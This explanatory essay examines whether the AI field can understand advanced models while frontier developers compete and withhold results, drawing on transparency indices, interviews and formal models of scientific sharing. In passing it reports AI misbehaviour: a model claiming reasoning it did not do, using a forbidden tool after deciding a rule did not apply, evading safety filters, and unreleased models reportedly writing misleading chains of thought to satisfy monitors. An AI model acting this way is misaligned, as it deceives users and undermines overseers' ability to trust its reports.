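# Can a field understand advanced AI when its best-informed groups compete and withhold results?

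## The question and what it turns on

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, know more about those models than anyone else. Because they sell competing products, they have reasons to keep much of that knowledge to themselves. Researchers disagree about whether the field, meaning everyone inside and outside these companies who does research on AI systems, can come to understand advanced AI while the companies compete and withhold results.

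Claude Opus 5, a language model that the US company Anthropic released in July 2026, shows how much two researchers' access to the same model can differ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the model, reports that staff tested snapshots from various points in training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. They also ran an automated review of summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of training, probed the model's internal activity, and monitored its behavior when colleagues used it for their own work before the public release. Staff with the right permissions could also examine the weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds), the training data and the records of failed experiments.

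A university researcher sends text to the same model through Anthropic's service and gets text back. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed model as one that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure, and returns text. The procedure may include instructions that the provider adds to every query, filters on the answer, or more than one model. The researcher can't read the training data, only Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) and a short passage about the data in the system card. Researchers can even be unsure which version of a closed model they are using. When outside researchers queried Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 for *MC-CXR* (2026), a test of how AI models read chest X-rays, none of the three providers returned an identifier for the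 exact version that had answered.

### How a frontier model is made

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another through connections of varying strength. These strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes how developers set the weights in stages.

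Developers first collect data, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. The model then goes through pretraining, the first and largest training stage, in which it learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples. When it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights to improve its predictions. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

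Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers may train it further on selected examples and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, receives a score, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check where an answer is clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and programming. Many recent models also learn at this stage to write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that precedes the answer. Finally, the developer adds filters, search tools and other software, uses the model internally or releases it, and keeps updating it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

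The developer chooses the data, the network design and the scoring rule, and the training algorithm then finds weights that score well. Nobody ever writes down how the model should solve a problem, and the weights come without an explanation. "You're sort of growing it," said Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in September 2026.

During training, Claude Opus 5 was given a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its chain of thought, it recalled that the answer to such puzzles is typically B, and it chose B without a clear picture of the pattern. It then told the user that it had worked out the answer from the way the diagonals meet. A scoring rule that checks only the letter would reward a lucky guess as much as a real solution, so a developer can record every step of the training and still not know whether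 it strengthened the habit of guessing or of solving.

### What "understanding" can mean

Understanding a model can mean knowing how its developers built it, predicting what it will do, or explaining why it behaves as it does. Secrecy affects some of these more than others.

Knowledge of construction is the most exposed to withholding. It consists of facts the developer has on file about what went into the data, how large the network is, which scoring rules the developer used, and what it tried and dropped. Outsiders could learn these facts without a scientific breakthrough if someone were willing to release them. The developer's own knowledge is also limited, since no person could read a dataset of that size, but most of the gaps in outsiders' knowledge of construction exist because a company withholds the information. Withholding here means keeping back any result, method or dataset that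 the holder could have published, whatever the motive.

Insiders have only a partial advantage in predicting how a model will behave. Anyone who can query a released model can test its behaviour without knowing how it was made, but insiders can test it months earlier and check more of its outputs. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Claude Opus 5, it caught the model trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked. An outsider sampling similar work would therefore need more than 10,000 completions, on average, to find one case. Even a company that owns every copy of a model can be wrong about how it will act outside tests. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape detection before release.

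Explanation is the hardest to get, with or without secrecy. In one case that Anthropic's monitoring picked up, a near-final version of Claude Opus 5 fetched a web page with a command-line tool that its instructions had told it not to use for that purpose. In its chain of thought, the model argued that the rule did not really apply. Anthropic then ran a tool that turns the model's internal activity into words, and the readouts suggested that the model was considering how a grader might judge its actions, although this was not a training exercise. Someone with access only to the model's text could not have made that observation, but it remains a suggestion because the readouts are themselves an interpretation. Anthropic also reports in the system card that the model voiced suspicion of being tested less often than its predecessors did, and calls the origins of the change unclear, even though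 the company had the weights, the data and the training history.

Work of this kind belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, which requires access to the model's weights. Michaelov and colleagues say it shares a broad goal with research that traces behaviour to the training data or the network's design. A developer that withholds the weights therefore blocks one route to explaining a model's behaviour, and releasing the weights without the training data still blocks another.

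### Common property and trade secrets

The classic sociological account of why scientists share their findings is Robert Merton's *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), which described four norms that he thought scientists feel bound by. He called one of them "communism", meaning common ownership. Findings come from past and present collaboration and belong to the community, and the discoverer keeps only recognition, such as a law that bears his name. Merton called secrecy "the antithesis of this norm", and he observed that people admired Henry Cavendish's talent but disapproved of his failure to communicate important discoveries.

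Merton thought competition was compatible with this arrangement. He described scientists as fierce rivals over who found something first. But recognition depends on publication, so the rivalry pushes them to publish results that others can use and try to refute. He attributed the rarity of fraud in science to that scrutiny by fellow experts, not to any special honesty among scientists. His essay concerns what scientists believe they ought to do. Later sociologists found that researchers also guard new findings until their priority is safe, though this secrecy ends when they publish.

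Publishing a trade secret, by contrast, destroys its value. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) for trade-secret protection covers scientific and technical information if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. A company that announces a better training method may gain some reputation, as a university scientist would, but it also gives the method to its rivals. Merton recognized this conflict and cited an American court ruling that an inventor's discovery is his absolute property, which he may keep from the public.

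The same document can reflect both ways of thinking. Before publishing a model's system card, Anthropic asked another of its models to compare a draft of the card's alignment section (on whether the model has goals or habits its makers would not want) with the company's internal discussions and flag important omissions. In the request, Anthropic expressed a general preference for transparency but also listed what it did not want to publish. Only the first item, competitively sensitive information, was commercial. The others were details that would draw attention to ways of misusing the model and claims the company had not yet substantiated.

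### Two rival answers

People who think that withholding cripples the field argue from the conditions Merton described. Suppose a developer reports that its model rarely deceives users. If nobody else can run the same test on the same version of the model, the field has to take the developer's word about a product it sells. Knowledge also accumulates more slowly. Companies that keep their failed experiments private may repeat one another's, and a student who might have seen why one failed never hears of it. Withholding also harms the developers. Each can see inside only its own models, so even the best-informed group may be unable to tell a general property of large models from a quirk of one company's training method.

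The opposing answer is that knowledge spreads anyway. The statute that protects trade secrets does not count reverse engineering or independent derivation as improper, so rivals may lawfully rediscover what a company hides. They may also use distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some information also leaks. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary about models that companies keep internal, reports that in 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. On this view, what limits understanding is the difficulty of the systems. According to Axios, every frontier developer now has a team whose job is to work out what its own AI is doing. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, wrote in September 2026 that auditing models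 was becoming very hard and would need new techniques. If people with full access are struggling, publication might only give more people the same unsolved problem. Secrecy may also encourage investment, since a company that could protect none of its advantage might not spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and then there would be less to share.

The two answers are less opposed than they sound, and much depends on what spreads. Distillation can transfer an ability from one model to another without any explanation of how the ability works. A hacker who steals results learns from them, but the rest of the field may not. If mostly capabilities and recipes leak out, the field could get better at building models without understanding them any better.

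Understanding also depends on the disclosure lag, the time between one group learning something and the rest of the field being able to know it. A lag of a year may do little harm to a theory that holds for every large network, but it could make a finding about one model nearly useless, because the developer may have moved on to a successor by then. AI Frontiers points out that the models behind the major AI products spend months inside the company before release, so outsiders start late even when the company publishes everything on release day.

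The difficulty of understanding advanced AI systems does not clearly show that secrecy matters little. Some hard problems are solved when many groups try different approaches, and keeping the weights from most of the people who would try hinders that work. Others require a new idea that more access would not provide. Nobody has established whether explaining AI models is the first kind of problem or the second, and the case for worrying about secrecy is much stronger if it is the first.

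### What the evidence could contribute

Surveys of what developers publish can show how much is left undisclosed and which facts are missing. They cannot measure how much the field would have learned from those facts, because a count of undisclosed items gives trivial and crucial facts equal weight. Formal models of rivals who choose whether to share show when sharing benefits a rival, under stated assumptions about prizes, costs and the risk that a competitor wins. They do not establish whether those assumptions fit AI companies.

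The most direct evidence on how secrecy affects later research comes from natural experiments, which use an outside event, such as a new law, to compare work that became more secret with similar work that did not. These studies can support causal claims, but they usually concern patents, medicines or some other technology, so applying their results to AI requires a separate argument. There are also historical cases in which governments or firms kept a whole line of research closed for years and the outcome is now known. These cases are few, and they differ from one another and from AI in more ways than anyone can control for.

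When a company withholds an AI finding and later publishes it, researchers can measure the delay and sometimes check whether others had reached the same result in the meantime. This sample is biased because it excludes results that are never disclosed. Outside studies of closed models test how much a determined researcher can recover without the developer's help, within the limits that Michaelov and colleagues set out, but they seldom reveal what the researcher missed. Finding that out requires comparing the outside view with the inside one. Embedded evaluators can make this comparison because they are outside reviewers who work within a developer, with access to its non-public systems and records. If they learn things that no outsider could have found, lack of access was the obstacle. If they are still as puzzled as the staff, the systems themselves are hard to understand. Either inference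 depends on how much the company lets the evaluators see and how much of it they may publish.

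## How much AI developers disclose, and why they withhold

The most systematic record of what AI companies make public is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile. A foundation model is a large model that people adapt to many uses, such as the language models behind chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average of 40.69 points out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Most of the drop from 2024 to 2025 comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored, rather than from companies becoming more secretive.

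### How the index scores a company

For the 2025 edition, the researchers checked 100 items, which they call indicators, for each company's flagship model. Thirty-four cover how the company built the model, 30 the model itself and its release, and 36 what happens once people use it. A company earns one point for each item it adequately discloses, such as the size of its training data or its five largest sources of licensed data.

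Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, prepared their own reports. The researchers used public documents to compile reports on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. They then sent the results to the companies, whose corrections and new disclosures raised the average score by almost 10 points.

Mistral, a French developer, fell from 55 points in 2024 to 18 in 2025, and Meta fell from 60 to 31. IBM rose from 64 to 95, the highest score in the index's history. The two years' scores are not directly comparable, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new indicators and revised the rest, often making them stricter. Earlier editions gave a point for any clear description of what a model could do, even one as vague as "text generation". In 2025 a company had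 to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for.

The group of companies changed too. Nine appear in both editions, and seven lost points, but the average loss across the nine was only five or six points because IBM and the software company Writer made large gains. The four companies new to the index (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 and pulled the overall figure down. Companies can also use their own reports to reveal facts they have never published elsewhere, and Mistral prepared one in 2024 but not in 2025.

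Some companies did disclose less over time in answer to the same questions. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, said in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024, but didn't name a supplier in 2025. Meta described which kinds of harmful behaviour it tried to prevent in Llama 2, but released no technical report for Llama 4.

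Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists the December 2025 edition as current, and no 2026 edition seems to have appeared. The 2025 scores therefore describe models that the companies have since replaced, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. They also predate enforcement of a European law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues expected that law to raise later scores, and Anthropic now publishes such a summary.

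### What companies hide and what they publish

The average share of points that companies earned in 2025 varied widely by subject, as these figures from Wan and colleagues show:

| Subject | Average share of points | Example of what the researchers looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | Size, languages and mix of topics |
| Usage data | 25% | How much people use the model, and for what |
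| Computing power | 26% | Amount used in training, energy and water |
| Impact | 29% | Which businesses and governments use the model |
| Risks | 32% | Results of risk tests made before release |
| Capabilities | 40% | Test results, with the code to repeat them |
| Release | 69% | Terms of use and a log of changes |
| Acceptable use | 69% | What customers may and may not do |

All 13 companies publish their terms of use, a change log and a list of permitted uses. These documents protect the company in a dispute or help customers build on the model. Eight companies disclose nothing about the properties of their training data. Only IBM names the sources of the data it licenses, and only IBM and Writer state how much computing power the final training run used.

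Twelve of the 13 companies report how well their models perform on tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM release the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat those tests. No company reports how much its training data overlaps with the test questions, so researchers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or was trained on the answer.

IBM's score of 95 is also weak evidence of how much frontier developers disclose. IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million, a small fraction of what a leading system costs. Wan and colleagues note that developers of the models thought to have used the most computing power disclose the least about it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain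 little from a high one.

Developers hold much of the evidence about their models' risks and share only part of it. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, treats this gap as a problem for governments as well as researchers.

### New rules on research papers

The index mostly covers product documentation, so it misses changes in what companies allow their scientists to publish. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google's AI research arm, DeepMind, had introduced tougher vetting of papers and a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI. Some of the seven current and former DeepMind research scientists the newspaper spoke to said the company was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit and findings that made its Gemini models look bad.

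Google DeepMind replied that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company added that it still published hundreds of papers a year, and that the changes spared researchers from working on papers that would never be approved. A company can publish hundreds of papers and still hold back the few that its rivals most want to read. An embargo adds six months to the disclosure lag, while a refusal could make it permanent. The newspaper's account does not show how many papers the company refused.

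### Models that outsiders cannot use

The index leaves out unreleased models. Evidence about them comes largely from people who work in the industry, and some of it is forecasts. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier developers, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. They asked whether companies would release models that could speed up AI research. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep such models internal and 20% expected a public release. The rest said it would depend on factors such as the company.

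According to the paper's abstract, more participants, 17 of 25, made the looser prediction that companies or governments would increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities to themselves. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or recommendations. The study records what some well-placed researchers expected in 2025, but it cannot show how common that expectation was.

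In November 2026, the news site Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than those they had released (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The report cites more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the companies' internal debates. These sources said staff were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models to the public and use them only internally. They also said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading chain of thought to satisfy the people monitoring them.

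If that account is right, some of the most important evidence about advanced AI concerns models that no outsider can query. But outsiders can't check the account, and people on one side of an internal argument may have been more eager to talk to a journalist. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when doing so cost it money.

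Some of the models' output is public. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture more than 150 years old, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. Other mathematicians can check a published proof line by line, but they learn very little from it about how the model found the proof or how it behaves on other tasks.

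The law has begun to cover internal deployment, which is a company's own use of its models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that California requires each large frontier developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from this use. A company can meet that requirement by explaining its procedures, without publishing what its staff observed.

### Why companies withhold

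Competition is the best-documented motive, because companies state it themselves. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said it withheld proprietary information to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property, according to Wan and colleagues. Google declined to disclose information on 30 and gave more specific reasons for some. It said, for example, that rivals could get an idea of its methods from the number of calculations used in training, combined with the model's size and a summary of its data.

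Participants gave the same motive in 12 of the interviews that Field and colleagues analysed, arguing that releasing a model that speeds up research would also speed up competitors. One concern was that rivals would copy a released model through distillation. Participants in ten interviews gave another reason: chips serving customers are not available for the company's own research. One of them guessed that $100,000 of computing could replace $1 million in researchers' salaries.

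These interviews concern whole models. Companies have less reason to withhold a model than a training method, because they earn money by selling access to models but lose no sales by keeping a method secret. Participants in ten transcripts expected financial pressure to push companies towards release. A start-up founder said that developers need to raise another $20 billion every year and must show investors growing revenue. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a commentary on the same choice, argues that a company that kept its best model to itself could use it to build superior products, but would probably destroy its income from selling access to developers.

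The evidence for legal motives is more indirect. Anthropic settled the copyright suit *Bartz v. Anthropic* for $1.5 billion, and Wan and colleagues argue that such cases discourage companies from describing their training data. Google instead said it withheld details of its data because of the risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material where a developer is likely to collect it. A company has little reason to announce that it fears a lawsuit, so the lack of an admission proves nothing either way. Wan and colleagues also point out that disclosing a model's risks could expose a company to claims from people the model later harms. That would help explain why 12 companies report capability tests while only four report risk tests done before release.

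Embarrassment is an even harder motive to document, because outsiders usually learn of a suppressed finding only through a leak. One current employee told the *Financial Times* that Google DeepMind had stopped a paper that showed Gemini was less capable or less safe than rival models. Most of the other evidence concerns social media companies. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children who used its virtual-reality products. The employees also said that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect such data. Meta responded that any deletion of data would have protected minors' privacy.

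The paper's closest case to AI research is that of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studied the ethics of AI at Google. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired her after she refused to retract work on the problems of large language models, although Google maintained that she had resigned. These cases establish that technology companies sometimes suppress unwelcome findings, but they don't show how often frontier developers do it. If lawyers can stop researchers from collecting the data, there may also be no finding to leak.

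Fear of misuse affects who can use the most capable models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how the two companies moved towards selective access, where they help decide which defenders may use their strongest hacking tools. The concern is plausible, because a model that finds weaknesses in software can help an attacker as easily as a defender. But selective access also lets a company keep selling the model, and it is unclear from the policy alone which consideration mattered more.

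*A Fable about the future of power*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that built-in safeguards stop outsiders from using Anthropic's Claude Fable model for frontier AI development, while Anthropic's own employees can. The article calls profit the most obvious reason for withholding that kind of access.

A company with security concerns can often outline a sensitive subject without giving the details that would help an attacker. Eight of the 13 companies in the index describe how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

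Lack of time is the reason for withholding with the least evidence behind it. One company declined to take part in the 2025 index because its team was too busy to prepare a report. Stanford CRFM says that only 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report that year, down from 74% in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Google was significantly late in releasing its documentation for Gemini 2.5, and that British lawmakers criticized the delay.

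A shortage of staff cannot fully explain why companies withhold information, since Writer, a start-up, scored 72 while far larger companies scored less than half that. Lack of time may be a bigger reason that failed experiments and minor results go unpublished, because they take effort to write up and bring little credit. Nobody has measured how many go unpublished.

### Reasons to publish anyway

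Frontier developers still publish a great deal, including unflattering results such as the misbehaviour described in the system card for Claude Opus 5. Axios reports that in December 2025 Google DeepMind released the largest open set of interpretability tools so far, which lets outside researchers look for differences between what a model writes and what happens inside it. OpenAI has published pretraining figures that it initially withheld.

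Researchers at rival companies also write papers together. In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped write *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues. It argued that reading a model's chain of thought is a useful but fragile way to catch bad behaviour, and urged developers to consider how their training decisions might destroy it. Because the paper set out a shared position and a research agenda, the researchers could agree on it without revealing how any of their companies trained its models.

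Scientists themselves push for publication because, as Merton argued, recognition depends on it. A former Google DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times* that being unable to publish is a career killer. *Fortune* reported in August 2026 that researchers leave companies where they cannot publish. Secrecy therefore makes it harder for a developer to hire and keep the best people, though a high enough salary may offset this.

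Some customers want disclosure as well. In the index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the other nine for describing how they built their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on the model's risks, and so asks harder questions than a person using a chatbot.

Companies often share tools for examining models more readily than recipes for training them, because the tools help rivals less. Every developer also benefits if its competitors avoid a public disaster. These incentives give some reason to hope that competition restricts research on safety and explanation less than it restricts research on capabilities. But the two kinds of research overlap, and a researcher studying why a model deceives its users may need the training data and scoring rules that the developer guards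 as trade secrets.

### What a disclosure score can say about understanding

The index would give a company one point for publishing how much water its training consumed and one for publishing the overlap between its training data and its tests, though the overlap would be far more useful to researchers interpreting the model's results. The researchers also award some points to companies that say they lack the information and name the supplier that has it. That is fair to the company, but the information remains undisclosed.

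A high score also doesn't mean that researchers can study the model closely. Writer scored 72 for a closed model, while DeepSeek scored 32 for R1, even though anyone can download R1's weights and examine its internal computations. None of the 100 indicators covers whether the developer can predict what its model will do or explain why, so a company could in principle score 100 even if its staff could do neither.

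A low score shows that outsiders lack particular facts about how a company built, tested or deployed its model, but it is a poorer guide to unpublished discoveries. The researchers can deduct a point when a company does not state the size of its training data, because they know that the data has a size. They could not deduct a point for an unpublished finding unless they knew that someone had made it.

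## Formal models of when competitors share

Economists and philosophers of science have built formal models of when a group that has made a discovery would gain by keeping it secret. They specify who is competing, what each competitor wants and what the winner gets, and calculate the best choice. In several of these models, selfish scientists share freely, but that result depends on how science rewards people, and companies earn money differently.

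### A race with two steps

Suppose two groups are working on a problem that takes two steps, and the first to finish both wins a prize worth V. One group has solved step one. If it stays silent, its head start gives it a probability p of finishing first, so on average it can expect pV. If it publishes, it earns credit c for step one, but its rival catches up and each group then has an even chance of the prize. Publishing is worth c + V/2. The group therefore gains from publishing only if

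c > (p − 1/2)V.

With V = 10 and p = 0.8, silence is worth 8 and publishing is worth 5 plus the credit c, so publishing is better only if c exceeds 3. If the head start were slight, with p = 0.55, c would only have to exceed 0.5.

University researchers can often meet this condition. Both their prize and the credit for step one consist largely of recognition, which brings citations, grants and jobs. A good paper on the first half of a famous problem could easily be worth a third of the whole prize.

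A company's prize is mostly revenue. If V is 100 and a well-received paper is still worth only 4, that is far below the 30 the company would need. The company can also earn money from step one secretly, by using a better training method in its own products. If secret use brings in an extra u that publication would eliminate, the credit has to exceed (p − 1/2)V + u. Recognition has some value to a company, mainly because it attracts researchers who want to publish, but that value doesn't grow in proportion to the size of the market.

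The condition also gives companies a reason to withhold some results and release others. If a finding would not help a rival win, publishing it does not change the company's own chances, so even a little credit justifies publishing. That may be why companies share tools for examining models more readily than training recipes.

### Credit for partial results

In the summer of 1958, the physicists Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes had worked out how a laser could function but had not built one. They published the idea and applied for a patent. Boyer (2014), in *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?*, uses their decision to show how hard it is to choose between publishing a partial result and withholding it. A competitor, Gordon Gould, filed a similar patent application the following year and lost because Schawlow and Townes had been first. But their paper also set off a race among American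 laboratories and helped the other teams, and in May 1960 Theodore Maiman built the first working laser.

Boyer, a philosopher of science, models two scientists who work through a chain of steps in order. In each period, both have the same chance of solving their next step. Under the priority rule, whoever publishes a step first gets all the credit for it, and the other scientist can then start from the published result. Boyer compares a scientist who publishes every step at once with one who saves everything for the end. If all the steps are equally hard and equally rewarded, publishing each step at once is the better strategy, however long the chain is. He assumes that the scientists care only about their own reward and that publication gives a rival everything needed to catch up, so his assumptions do not favour openness.

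Uneven rewards can reverse the result. When research is hard, a selfish scientist should hide the first of two steps if the second is worth more than about twice as much. In a simplified version, call the rewards v1 and v2, and suppose the rival publishes whatever it finds. A scientist who hides step one has an even chance of finishing step two before the rival finishes step one, which earns both rewards. Otherwise the rival publishes step one, takes v1, and the two compete on equal terms for v2. Hiding is worth ½v1 + ¾v2 on average, and publishing is worth v1 + ½v2, so hiding is better when v2 is more than twice v1. Boyer also finds that a scientist should hide a hard step if the next one is more than about twice as easy.

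Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, extends this to any number of scientists, who may work at different speeds and may publish some results while hiding others. He proves that they will all share every result immediately if each expects at least as much credit per month of work on the early stages as on the later ones, a condition he calls Proportional Credit. Sharing is then the only equilibrium, meaning the only combination of strategies from which no scientist would gain by switching alone.

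Heesen gives two examples, each with two stages worth 16 points apiece. In the first, one scientist works three times as fast as the other. If both publish immediately, the fast one expects 24 points and the slow one 8. Hiding results while the other publishes would lower the fast scientist's expected credit to 23¼ points and the slow one's to 5¾. In the second example, the scientists are equally fast, but the second stage takes only a third as long as the first. Each gains a point by hiding results from a rival who publishes, so both end up hiding. They still expect 16 points each, the same as if both had shared, but they may both have to solve the first stage separately, and everyone else waits longer for the result.

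Scientists can learn to share without doing this mathematics. Heesen also considers scientists who occasionally try the other strategy and keep it if it earned them more credit than their previous one. When Proportional Credit holds, a group of these scientists eventually learns to share and then does so most of the time. He thinks this can help explain how Merton's norm of common ownership arose and why it lasts.

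These two models leave out a side effect of publishing partial results. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016), a study of how scientists choose what to work on, points out that some may leave the race after the easy stages, though they would have stayed to the end if they could publish only the complete solution. A field might therefore learn the first half of an answer sooner but have fewer people working on the second.

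Frontier developers are unlikely to satisfy Proportional Credit, which would require them to expect as much reward per month of work from publishing research along the way as from the finished product. Most of their revenue comes from the product. More importantly, scientists must reveal a result to claim their reward for it, whereas a company can earn money at each stage of its work by selling access to a model every few months, without ever explaining how it made the model.

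Heesen also limits his explanation to results large enough to publish. He notes that scientists share far less of the material that is too small or too detailed for a paper, such as raw data or the particulars of a method. Much of what AI developers withhold is of this kind, including failed training runs and the exact code used for a test. He proposes giving people credit for sharing such material, which might persuade a company's researchers but not the executive who decides what they may release.

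### Whether sharing needs enforcement

The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David took a less optimistic view in *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994). They distinguished science, which rewards people for putting their work in the public domain, from technology, which rewards them for owning it and keeping it secret. They also saw a tension within science between the duty to disclose and the urge to win. According to AcaWiki's summary, they thought strong norms and repeated dealings among the same scientists limited many of the resulting problems. In an earlier paper, *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985), they had argued that conflicts between the goals of scientists and technologists create a lasting need for public money to sustain the scientific attitude.

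The philosopher Michael Strevens gives enforcement a larger role. In *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* (2017), he argues that the priority rule encourages scientists to publish after a discovery but to keep their data, methods and early ideas secret until then. All scientists would be better off if everyone shared, but each is tempted to use the others' results and give nothing back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Strevens concludes that self-interested scientists should be willing to sign a contract that binds everyone to share.

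Some invented numbers show how the dilemma works. Suppose each of two groups, working alone, has a 50% chance of ever solving a problem, and that seeing the other's results would raise this to 70%. If both groups are capable of solving it, each is equally likely to get there first. The chance that a group makes the discovery first then depends on both decisions:

| | Rival shares | Rival withholds |
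|---|---|---|
| Group shares | 45.5% | 32.5% |
| Group withholds | 52.5% | 37.5% |

Each group gains by withholding, whatever its rival does. But if both withhold, each has a 37.5% chance of solving the problem first, compared with 45.5% if both share. If both shared, the risk that nobody ever solves it would also fall from 25% to 9%.

Repeated races can make sharing worthwhile without a formal contract. In this example, a group that secretly stops sharing gains 7 percentage points in the current race. If the rival notices and never shares again, the group loses 8 points in every later one. Sharing is then the better choice as long as there is at least a 47% chance of another race after each one. But this depends on the rival noticing, and a withheld result is very hard to detect. The threat of losing future sharing also weakens if a company believes that the present race will permanently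 settle who leads the industry.

Heesen and Strevens reach opposite conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about what scientists are rewarded for and whether the project can fail. In Heesen's model, each stage earns credit when a scientist publishes it, and someone always completes the project, so one scientist's gain is another's loss. Strevens considers material that scientists would share before they have anything to publish, and he allows that everyone may fail. Heesen accepts that Strevens is arguably more realistic about failure, and leaves open whether credit for partial results would still be enough to produce sharing if a project could fail.

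Heesen also suggests a way to test the two explanations. If sharing rests on a contract, a secretive scientist's direct competitors should complain most, because they have been cheated. On Heesen's account, those competitors benefit from the secrecy, and the loudest complaints should come from people working on nearby problems, who wait longer for a result they could use. The complaints about AI companies in the transparency index come from the university researchers who compile it, which fits Heesen's prediction, but rivals that keep secrets themselves may have other reasons to stay quiet.

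*For Money or Glory?*, a study of scientific secrecy at universities, attributes the growth in secrecy to a combination of commercial ties and stronger competition for priority. This suggests that academic credit alone may not keep science open, because credit encourages scientists to publish finished results but can also encourage them to guard the data behind those results.

AI companies would find it difficult to agree on a contract to share everything. Strevens's argument assumes that sharing does not change who is likely to win when several groups could succeed. Suppose one group in the example above is far enough ahead to win nine out of ten races in which both groups could succeed. Its overall chance of making the discovery first is 47.5%. If sharing raised both groups' chances of success to 70% but also erased the lead, its chance of being first would drop to 45.5%, and it would refuse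 to sign. If sharing left its lead intact, that chance would rise to about 65%. Companies would therefore find it easier to accept a contract limited to results that do not alter the order of the competitors, such as reports of dangerous behaviour. They would still dispute which results qualify, because a discovery about why models fail can also help a rival build better ones.

### Two costs of silence

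The models above concern what a competitor gains. Two simple calculations with invented numbers illustrate what the rest of the field can lose.

Suppose there are 100 ideas worth trying, and each of four groups has time to test 25. If they divided the list, they would cover all 100. If each group keeps its choices secret and picks at random, it has a 75% chance of missing any given idea, and the chance that all four miss it is 0.75⁴, or 32%. Together they would cover about 68 ideas. Covering 95 this way would take 11 groups.

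Real researchers do not choose ideas at random. They overlap more than the calculation implies if they all pursue the ideas that look most promising, and less if some deliberately look where others don't. The size of the problem can be measured, as economists have done for inventors after a change in patent law. Repeating someone's work can also be valuable, because two groups that get the same answer have stronger evidence than one. But as Heesen observes, that benefit depends on sharing. If two companies secretly run the same failed experiment, both pay for it and neither knows that the other has confirmed its result.

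The second harm of withholding results is that mistakes last longer. Suppose a finding contains an error and each person who checks it has a 20% chance of noticing. The probability that the error survives is 0.8³, or 51%, after three independent checks and about 1% after 20. A company that shows a result to three colleagues is therefore much more likely to keep believing something false than a field in which 20 groups examine it.

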